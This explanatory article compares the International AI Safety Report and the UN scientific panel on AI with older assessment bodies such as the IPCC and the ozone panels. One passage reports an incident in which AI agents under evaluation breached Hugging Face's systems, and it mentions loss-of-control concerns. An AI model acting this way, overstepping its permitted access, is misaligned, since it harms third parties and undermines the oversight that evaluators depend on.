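# International scientific assessment of AI risks and capabilities

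## What a scientific assessment does for governments

In a scientific assessment, experts review the existing research on a subject for governments and judge which findings are solid, which are disputed and what is still unknown. Experts assessed the damage to the ozone layer before governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long assessed climate change. Since 2023 governments have set up two such efforts for artificial intelligence: the International AI Safety Report ("the Safety Report"), which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel"), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

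In 2007 the US National Academies compared eight environmental assessments to draw lessons for a federal climate programme. They defined assessments as "collective, deliberative processes" in which experts review and synthesise existing knowledge to meet the needs of particular users. The experts have to reach a joint judgement through debate, not just summarise the literature, for people who have a decision to make. The National Academies treat the report as optional. Some assessments never produce one, and when decision makers take part, the process can influence them as much as any document.

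### Research, testing and advice

Assessors weigh many research reports against one another and judge how far the studies agree and how much confidence they deserve. The author guide from IPBES (2018), the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, rules out new primary research but lets assessors re-analyse data and models to answer a specific question. The National Academies conclude that neither the usual criteria for good science nor those for democratic policymaking fit an assessment, since it connects the two activities and belongs to neither.

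Testing a model is different from scientific assessment, although people often call it "assessment" too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners", which left time to examine the model's capabilities before the public launch on 9 July. Such testing measures one product. A scientific assessment would later use the results, if anyone published them, to study a more general question, such as how well tests before release predict a model's behaviour afterwards.

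The UN Panel and the Safety Report are both meant to inform governments' choices without recommending one. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the Panel, asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a common phrase in this field. Under this rule, assessors may examine a safety measure, describe what it has achieved and say where it fails, but they may not tell a government to adopt it. The rule appeals to governments because countries that disagree about regulation can still accept a common description of the problem.

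The National Academies observe that an assessment limited to the state of the natural world and the causes of change can mostly avoid values such as costs, benefits and attitudes to risk, which makes it easier to win trust. An assessment of impacts has to deal with those values, and both AI bodies work largely on impacts, since listing something as a risk implies that people have reason to care about it.

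Word choice can also convey a position. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the Panel's definition of AI, apparently meant to be neutral, obscures the people who build the systems, and that policies drawing on the report will do the same. By his own account, the report also traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so it does not leave those people out entirely. His objection still counts against the view that leaving out recommendations is enough to make a text neutral.

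### The evidence dilemma

Governments often have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is conclusive. The second full edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and evaluate. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to AI's risks.

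Governments may have to decide whether to block the release of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and run, before the evidence about its risks is complete. In 2025, several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and they released the models with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models and run them where nobody is monitoring, and that developers cannot recall them. If a model with the same test results were about to be released with open weights, waiting to see whether anyone misused it would mean allowing a release that could not be reversed. However, blocking it would forgo research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources of their own, and the help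 to novices might turn out to be slight.

When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced its first report, it said that policymakers cannot govern AI well without scientific evidence, yet once the science is clear "it may be too late to act on it". Bengio and colleagues describe a very similar problem, but they include the drawbacks of acting early as well as those of waiting. The UN Panel's sentence mentions only the drawbacks of waiting, so a reader who starts from it already leans towards early action.

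An assessment can reduce the dilemma, though not remove it, by setting out what researchers have established and where the gaps are, so that a government at least knows how limited the evidence is. But assessments take time to produce. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report drew on evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February. GPT-5.6 was released to the public in July, so officials could consult the report on what was known about testing models in general, but it could not contain anything about that model.

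### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

The obvious way to judge an assessment is to ask whether governments decided better because of it. The National Academies explain why this seldom works. Economic analysis and politics sway decision makers too, nobody can cleanly separate out the assessment's share, and a fair verdict needs years of hindsight. Scholars therefore look at three properties that plausibly make an assessment more likely to have an effect:

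- **Credibility:** is the science sound? Respected experts, accepted data and methods, and peer review all help.
- **Legitimacy:** was the process fair to those affected? People look at who took part, who chose them and whether anyone listened to objections.
- **Salience:** does the assessment answer the questions governments actually have, in terms they can use and at a time when they can use them?

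The usual reference for credibility, salience and legitimacy is *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* by David Cash and colleagues (2003), which argues that efforts to put science to use succeed more often when they raise all three together. The terms are older, and the National Academies cite work going back to 1971. A working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, makes the argument more fully, drawing on cases from farming, fisheries, water management and El Niño forecasting. The framework has since been used well outside environmental policy. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it to health advice, under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

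Cash and colleagues argue that whether an assessment is credible, fair or useful depends on who is judging it. An American senator and a Zimbabwean farmer can read the same forecast and disagree on all three. The farmer wants to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall, so a forecast of the total alone may be excellent science and still not change what the farmer does. Few users can check the science themselves, so they judge it by who wrote it, the organisation's record and whether the process looked like science or like bargaining between interests.

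They also argue that each property has a threshold, and that strength in two cannot make up for failure in the third. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, which addressed questions of little interest to its main audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC concentrated on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but ran into trouble over legitimacy when participants from developing countries began to ask why it included so few of their scientists and so little of their perspective.

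Raising one property can lower another, as the role of governments shows. When governments help to choose the questions and review the drafts, they are more likely to get answers they can use and to regard the process as fair. But their involvement can also make the science look as if politicians had distorted it, and it takes time. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC, where governments review drafts and approve the summaries, needs six to seven years for a cycle. This allows thorough review, which helps credibility, but for AI it would ruin salience. A cycle that began when ChatGPT launched in late 2022 would end in late 2028 at the earliest.

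The UN Panel has instead given up some review to gain salience. Between its annual reports it can issue thematic briefs, short publications on one issue, which Oweke says receive less scientific scrutiny. The first covered a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel released the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The timing was excellent for salience, but it left far less room for review than an IPCC chapter gets.

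The properties can also reinforce each other. Cash and colleagues note that when scientists from developing countries join an assessment dominated by rich countries, they can add missing knowledge and raise questions that matter to more governments, and those governments then have more reason to see the result as partly their own. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that they have found no formula for balancing the properties.

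### The two bodies and their timeline

The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recounts that 30 countries agreed at Bletchley to develop such a report and that the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, provided the secretariat and named the IPCC as the inspiration. More than 100 experts contribute, including an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Short Key Updates appear between full editions. The second full edition (International AI Safety Report, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

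The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly adopted its founding resolution without a vote. The Panel has a wider scope than the Safety Report, covering AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, but its remit excludes military uses. Each year it presents a report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Global Dialogue"), a UN meeting of governments and other interested parties created by the same resolution. Bengio, who also leads the Safety Report, co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry in the UN Innovation Network's library dated 20 November 2026, records a further brief after the one on the OpenAI incident. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International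 Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

The full editions of the Safety Report have come out in time for the international AI summits, while the UN Panel follows the UN's calendar.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Thirty countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agree to develop an international report on advanced AI |
| May 2024 | The interim Safety Report comes out, in time for the AI Seoul Summit |
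| September 2024 | The General Assembly decides, in its Global Digital Compact, to establish a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI |
| 29 January 2025 | The first full Safety Report comes out, ahead of the Paris summit in February |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| 15 October 2025 | The first Key Update to the Safety Report comes out |
| 3 February 2026 | The second full Safety Report comes out, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India |
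| 3 March 2026 | The UN Panel holds its first meeting, in New York |
| 1 July 2026 | The UN Panel releases its Preliminary Report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | The UN Panel releases its first thematic brief, on AI agents and loss of human control |
| November 2026 | A UN Panel brief on AI capacity-building follows |

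## Older assessment panels and the proposals to copy them for AI

People who proposed an international panel on AI nearly always named the IPCC as their model. It is the best-known body of its kind, but governments have set up others that work quite differently, and some are faster. IPBES assesses biodiversity. Three panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether a substance or an exposure can cause cancer.

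| | IPCC | IPBES | Ozone panels | IARC reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Member governments, after experts draft an outline | Member governments, from a ranked list of requests | Parties to the Montreal Protocol | IARC, guided by outside advisers |
| Who picks the experts | An elected bureau, mostly from government and observer nominations | A standing panel of experts, from nominations | Co-chairs whom the parties appoint, largely from nominations | IARC, after checks for conflicts of interest |
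| Review of drafts | Experts, then experts and governments; governments approve the summary | Much the same | Expert review; no government approval | Members review one another's drafts, then agree a verdict at a meeting |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | About three years | Four years, with yearly technology reports | About a year per review |
| What it feeds | UN climate talks | Biodiversity treaties | Decisions to tighten the Protocol | National regulators, if they choose |

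The IPCC's members are governments. Experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline, and the governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report, what it will cover, when it is due and how much it may cost. Under the IPCC's amended procedures (IPCC, 2013), an elected bureau for each working group picks the authors, mostly from lists that governments and observer organisations send in, though it may add people it knows through their publications. Author teams should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more. Experts get six to eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts get at least eight weeks for the second. Review editors check that the authors have taken every comment into account, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* page, expert reviewers put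 themselves forward, so critics with relevant expertise can take part without an invitation. Governments finally approve the summary line by line.

The minimum periods for those two review rounds total fourteen weeks, in a cycle that lasts six or seven years. Most of the time goes into agreeing on outlines, recruiting hundreds of authors, writing three large volumes and a synthesis, and negotiating the summaries. A panel on AI could keep both rounds and still publish every year, provided its reports were much shorter.

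Government control over the timetable also leads to disputes. The IPCC is now working on its seventh set of reports, and governments cannot agree when the three main volumes should come out. They care a great deal about the date because the reports feed into the climate talks. Some want all three volumes in time for the next "global stocktake", the review of progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to end in 2028. Others say that this would rush the science. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four options that remained after an October meeting in Addis Ababa, under which the last volume would arrive between September 2028 and July 2029. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027, less than a month before the money ran out, and put off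 the timetable until March.

IPBES has a similar structure but takes more of its agenda from outside. Its secretariat compiles requests, and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel ranks them, partly by likely benefit and cost. The Plenary of member governments then decides which assessments to start. Under the IPBES guide, the expert panel also selects authors from the nominees. IPBES has a fast-track procedure as well as its standard one, and it allows the use of indigenous and local knowledge and reports outside the academic literature. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, think this flexibility made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, and they cite a 2019 review that urged it to contribute more to policy.

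The ozone panels advise governments that are already bound by a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Article 6 requires those governments to reassess their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, with expert panels reporting beforehand. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and ecosystems, and a third the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The technology panel works through committees on uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection, and many committee members have been engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. It reports every year and handles specific requests from governments between reports. When governments asked to keep using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in asthma inhalers, the panel examined whether patients had adequate alternatives. The first panels reported in 1989. A year later, in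 London, governments replaced the treaty's planned halving of CFC production with a complete phase-out by 2000.

IARC assesses only how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, a much narrower question than any of these bodies addresses. It leaves others to estimate the size of the danger at ordinary levels of exposure. Processed meat and tobacco smoking are in the same category because the evidence is convincing for both, although smoking is far more dangerous. The agency calls for data and experts about a year ahead, and the experts then meet for about eight days to decide on the classification. Company representatives may observe but not vote, and the experts rely on publicly available evidence. In 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while the European Food Safety Authority, which also considered unpublished industry studies, found it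 unlikely to be a cancer hazard. The two bodies' methods also differed in other ways, but the case shows how much a conclusion can depend on whether assessors admit evidence that companies hold.

### The French–Canadian panel and its American critics

Canada and France made the first serious attempt to build such a body for AI. In June 2018 their ministers called for an "international study group" in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). The group would include government experts, scientists, and people from industry and civil society. It would work independently and have a small permanent staff. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a mandate for the group that December at a conference in Montreal, during Canada's G7 presidency. By then it was called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a name that echoed the IPCC's.

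The panel would review work done elsewhere and produce reports and assessments when its members asked for them, much as the IPCC prepares special reports at governments' request. But the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada also gave it the mission to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" in line with human rights, inclusion and economic growth. The IPCC's rules call for summaries that are neutral on policy. The panel would have started with a policy goal, which gave governments that distrusted that goal a reason to distrust the panel too.

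Chivot's *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* attacked the plan in the week of the Montreal conference as a setback for international cooperation. Opposition from the US government was more consequential. By early 2020 the other six G7 members backed the plan, and WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* called the United States "the lone holdout". Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and hold back the technology. She also said it would duplicate work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly rich countries that already had a network of AI experts and a set of AI principles. Cédric O, France's digital minister, replied that without common rules, uses of AI such as China's surveillance of its population could spread. His reply is unlikely to have reassured Washington,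 because it presented the panel as a step towards rules.

The United States joined in May 2020, after the founders had narrowed the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press (*US Joins International AI Panel*) that American negotiators had worked to make clear the group would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body". He also presented membership as a way to counter China. By then the group had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) attributes the change to American membership, saying the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But the new name was in use months before the United States joined, so if Brookings is right about the motive, the founders changed the name to persuade the Americans to join.

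The Partnership launched with fifteen founding members and nearly doubled in size within four years, but it did not become an IPCC for AI. Brookings blames the Partnership's structure, funding and purpose. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so other members felt little ownership. Contributions were small, voluntary or in kind, and staff turned over often. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, while several governments insisted that the experts produce practical tools for carrying out policies made elsewhere. In July 2024 the Partnership merged with the OECD's AI work. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page now describes 46 member countries plus the European Union and a community of over 500 experts, who offer technical advice and run projects.

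Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The sum is modest by government standards, but the guarantee is harder to get. Technology companies or a few rich countries could provide the money, though Brookings warns that they would attach conditions.

### An IPCC without the governments

The idea came back in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government. About two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They argued that politicians did not yet understand what they were trying to regulate, and that a panel could tell them which models existed, what those models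 could do and how they might develop over the next three years. Like the IPCC, the panel would produce regular assessments and do no original research. They also wanted it to avoid making policy proposals.

A week later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles. Its seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The panel would concentrate on safety and security, have stable funding and hold no regulatory power. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel able to share detailed information. It would also help to create common measures of AI progress where none existed. That role is in tension with the promise to stay out of primary research, and it would give the panel a stake in whether people believed results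 from measures it had helped to design.

The larger departure from the IPCC was Suleyman and Schmidt's plan to put computer scientists and researchers in charge of the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". This would save time and keep ministers from influencing the wording. But governments find it hard to disown an IPCC summary partly because their own delegates agreed to it, and a purely expert panel would have to earn that acceptance in some other way. The IPCC also works mainly from literature that anyone can consult, while the new panel would depend on companies choosing to share what they knew. The proposal acknowledged that full access might not be possible, in which case the panel would use public information. Several of the people who proposed the panel ran or had run AI companies, so they had useful knowledge of the problem and also an interest in a body that could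 ask for information but not demand it.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon also called for an IPCC-like body, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. At Bletchley, governments chose a single report under Bengio's direction, with a mandate of about a year, rather than a permanent panel.

### One panel or two

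The short mandate left open what should come next, just as the UN was negotiating its own panel. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the efforts could fit together. Pouget and colleagues drew on the workshop to argue that no single body could do everything governments wanted. A report only on the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology, while a broader report would take longer and cause more disagreement. Involving officials in the drafting would win their support but could weaken the findings, especially where experts had to judge how likely future events were.

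They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, with scientists and governments jointly producing a broad report over several years. A separate group of independent scientists would publish at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, building on Bengio's report but with a permanent home and long-term funding. Governments might endorse the second group's questions, but scientists would control the text of its report.

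Finding a host institution for the assessment was difficult. The new network of government AI safety institutes had technical expertise but few members, and it was unclear whether China could join. The OECD had long produced annual expert reports, but many countries saw it as a rich nations' club. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but often had to raise money project by project. Pouget and colleagues left the choice open and suggested continuing the British-led process in the meantime.

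Pouget and colleagues also considered a UN precedent that gives governments a smaller role. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) consists of scientists from 31 countries and reports directly to the General Assembly. Governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI. They argued that radiation science is fairly stable and that the committee does not address safety standards or the economic benefits of nuclear technology, whereas AI changes quickly and is closely tied to economic and security interests. However, rapid change is also a reason to avoid a long government approval process, which weakens their objection.

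The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of around 40 experts whom the Secretary-General convened in 2023, was more favourable to the precedent. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, named both the IPCC and UNSCEAR as examples to learn from. It recommended a panel of specialists from many disciplines, who would serve voluntarily and in a personal capacity. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could help with development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. Its findings would go to a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and others, a relationship the Advisory Body compared to that between the IPCC and the UN climate conference.

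The advisers' main argument for putting the panel in the UN was representation. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* that the advisers did not propose an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but said that governments might need something stronger if the risks grew.

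A few days later governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. It left the panel's procedures to later negotiations, which ended in resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

So governments ended up with two assessments, but not with the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues had recommended. The UN Panel has the breadth they wanted, but it publishes every year and experts control its work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the IPCC and IPBES each gave a plenary of member states the power to set the rules of procedure. The resolution on the UN Panel did not specify how its rules would be set. Neither AI body has such a plenary, which is the feature that most distinguishes the IPCC from an ordinary committee of experts.

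### Where the climate comparison breaks down

When governments founded the IPCC in 1988, climate scientists already had a physical theory. Researchers had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat and had measured its rise in the atmosphere continuously since 1958. They disagreed about how much warming to expect and how fast, but they largely agreed on what to measure and why. New studies could refine an assessment without making it obsolete, so a report that took six years to write was still useful when it came out.

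AI researchers have no comparable theory. They can often predict how a model's average error will fall as they train it with more computing power, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities or dangerous behaviours will appear. The UN High-level Advisory Body acknowledged in 2024 that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully or predict how it would develop. A test result may also describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Assessors of AI therefore have to spend more effort judging whether old findings still apply.

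The other large difference is access to evidence. Public agencies run much of the world's climate monitoring and share the results, but Pouget and colleagues point out that private companies own much of the most recent information about AI capabilities, use and impacts. They suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the government safety institutes, could collect this data and filter or anonymise it before passing it on.

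The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work, but its authors may also use government and industry reports if they check the quality, and unpublished material if reviewers can see it. An AI panel could adopt the same rule. It would let in most of what AI researchers post online, which would address the concern some people have about relying on peer review when so much AI research appears first in preprints or company reports. It would not help with a test result that a company refuses to show to any reviewer.

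The politics of AI and climate change differ less than people tend to assume. Climate change affects energy, trade and growth in every country. The American objection to a name that only sounded like the IPCC's, and this year's struggle over the IPCC timetable, suggest that the climate panel never had a calm political setting. Pouget and colleagues consider AI more caught up in geopolitical rivalry than climate change, and they may be right, because governments see AI as a source of military and economic power.

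The IPCC assesses scenarios because future emissions depend on human decisions. It estimates, for example, the range in which warming will probably fall if emissions follow a given path. AI's future also depends on human decisions, and assessors can use the same method for different rates of progress or levels of safeguards, although they have far less theory to connect the assumptions to the outcomes.

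The comparison with the IPCC is most useful for particular procedures. An AI panel can copy its open call for reviewers, published replies to comments and efforts to recruit authors from poorer countries without copying its six-year cycle. The IPCC's authority is harder to copy because it comes from decades of repeated work and from governments' role in approving the results.

### Would the ozone panels be a better model?

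The ozone panels look like a better fit on speed and access to companies. The technology panel reported every year and brought in people who knew from their own work whether a factory could do without a given chemical. An academic reviewing published papers would have struggled to find that out. Similarly, engineers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, know things about the cost of safeguards or the reliability of tests that outsiders can only estimate.

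The questions were also practical. Governments asked whether a substitute existed, what it cost and how soon industry could switch. Equivalent questions for AI might be whether developers can make an open-weight model's safeguards harder to remove, or how much monitoring AI agents in use would cost. A small committee could answer such a question in months, and governments could ask again the next year.

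The ozone model is an imperfect fit for AI. Full ozone assessments come only every four years, so only the technology panel works quickly. That panel also advised governments that had already agreed by treaty to cut the chemicals and wanted to know how far and how fast to go. There is no comparable agreement on AI, and the Global Dialogue cannot make binding decisions, so a technology panel for AI might give excellent advice that no government was obliged to consider.

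Industry's incentives were different too. Once governments had restricted CFCs, some chemical companies stood to gain from selling substitutes, and many manufacturers that used CFCs wanted alternatives that worked. These interests often competed, so experts from one company had reason to challenge claims from another. Frontier AI developers also compete, and one may gladly point out a weakness in a rival's safeguards. But they share an interest in playing down risks that would justify expensive rules for all of them. There are also only a handful of these developers, and few engineers outside them have comparable experience. An AI panel that copied the ozone committees would need independent testers to check what the company experts told it.

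Governments seem unlikely to accept such an arrangement inside the UN Panel. During the negotiations they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it, but Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations describes wide agreement that it needed protection from large technology companies. A separate technical committee might be easier to defend if company engineers were a minority of its members and were openly identified as such. It would suit questions about what developers can do and how much it would cost. Adding company engineers would not settle whether AI systems might one day escape human control, because experts disagree about the theory itself.

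## How the International AI Safety Report is commissioned and written

The Safety Report has a much weaker legal basis than the older panels. No treaty requires it, and no assembly of governments votes on its outline. Its mandate is a short statement that the British hosts issued on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), the countries at the summit agreed to "support the development" of an international, independent report on the most advanced AI. The report would summarise existing research, identify priorities for new work and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. The governments wanted it before the next summit.

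The statement also named Bengio as Britain's choice of chair. It noted that he sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board but did not mention a search or a vote. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, elect its chair. Britain's approach was faster, and Bengio published a first edition within about six months. But his authority rests on one government's choice, which the others accepted.

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio writes that his mandate came from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The list attached to the Bletchley statement has 29 countries and the EU. New Zealand was not on it but later nominated an adviser, which brought the number of countries to 30.

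The report changed its name twice. It began as the "State of the Science" report. On 1 February 2024, the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced a "re-branded" International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, along with the first members of the Expert Advisory Panel. By January 2025 the report was called the International AI Safety Report, with a version of the longer name as a subtitle. The later names fit the mandate better than the original, which suggested a survey of a whole field, because governments had asked only about capabilities and risks.

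### Who does what

The rules date from the same day in February 2024. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording, and no other role carries a veto. He appoints the writers and senior advisers, and chairs the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises him.

About a third of the contributors do the writing. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, who ran the writing team with Bengio and three chapter leads. Four "core writers" and a writing group of 24 worked under them. Members of the writing group draft sections in their own field and need not be senior. The University of Cambridge (2026) reported that one of its PhD students, Tiancheng Hu, co-wrote the section on what current systems can do.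 Several of the 2025 edition's writers worked at think tanks or research groups such as Epoch AI, Demos and the Brookings Institution, although the UK government described the writers as academics.

The senior advisers are prominent researchers who give the writers direction and comment on a full draft. The 24 advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. Economists, engineers and a former member of the European Parliament also took part. This range of views may give some reassurance to readers who distrust Bengio's own views on AI risk, though the advisers cannot block any of the text.

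Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country or organisation nominates one member, and the panel must meet at least twice while each report is being developed. Under the rules, members may comment on drafts, and the chair decides what to do with the comments. The 2026 edition says that the panel gave "technical feedback only". This is a smaller role than Bengio described when the panel was announced, when he said that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing".

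Governments have nominated very different kinds of people as experts. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025, many nominees are professors or heads of research institutes. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, and Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony. The American member was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, and the Turkish member ran his ministry's department for EU and foreign relations. Officials like these can tell the writers what a government needs to know, but they are hardly independent of their governments. Under the same notice, members are also expected to promote the findings at home, a duty absent from the 2024 rules. Two seats were empty at the time, and Australia later filled its seat with Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to Australia's Department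 of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

The 2024 rules do not mention reviewers from companies and civil society, who joined as the project grew. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), acknowledges comments from only five organisations, all based in Britain and one of them the government's own AI Safety Institute. When it released that edition, the UK government (2024) promised to gather input from a wider range of contributors for the next. The number of civil-society reviewers named rose from 19 in the 2025 edition to 30 in the 2026 edition, and the number of companies rose from 14 to 18. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, while OpenAI is listed only for the second. About 70 individuals also read parts of the 2026 edition informally.

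The writers took comments on the 2025 edition from both companies and governments, and Bengio thanked the company reviewers for making the report more comprehensive. The UK government's statement that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" therefore cannot be literally true. It would be fairer to say that neither companies nor governments could insist on a change.

The secretariat does the administrative work. It recruits the writers, sets up and convenes the panel, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises the chair on whom to appoint and on how to make the text suitable for officials. These tasks give it no formal say over the findings, but they involve it in every stage of the writing. In 2026, nine of its 14 members worked at the UK AI Security Institute and the other five at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

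### From outline to publication

The second full edition took about a year. Planning ran from February to July 2025, with help from Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the first edition, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead. The main decision in that phase, made after consultations, was to limit the report to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded subjects the first edition had covered, such as copyright and environmental damage. Bengio explained that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's work. The chair makes the final decision on scope, but in the interim edition he credited the Expert Advisory Panel with shaping it before the panel saw a draft.

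The writers then review the literature. The rules let them cite work that has not been peer reviewed, but they must use "only high-quality sources" and point out the limits of the evidence. The rules do not define high quality, and unlike the IPCC's, they do not tell writers to prefer peer-reviewed work where it exists. Much therefore depends on the judgement of section writers and on reviewers who know a subfield well enough to notice a weak study. Checking the sources is a large job, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,451 references in the second edition.

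Review happens in two rounds. Specialists from outside the team first read early drafts. The team then combines the sections into one draft and sends it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and the companies and civil-society groups. This way, a virologist can correct the section on biological weapons before 30 governments see it.

The chair and the secretariat try to get panel members to agree. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views", but the contents lists of the two full editions don't show one.

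The team handles comments from the other reviewers more loosely. Bengio and colleagues write that it considers all feedback and incorporates it "where appropriate". The rules call for an open process but do not require the team to publish comments and replies, as the IPCC does. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell what Meta or the Chinese nominee asked for, or why the writers agreed or refused. Publishing the comments would take little effort and make the claim of independence much easier to check.

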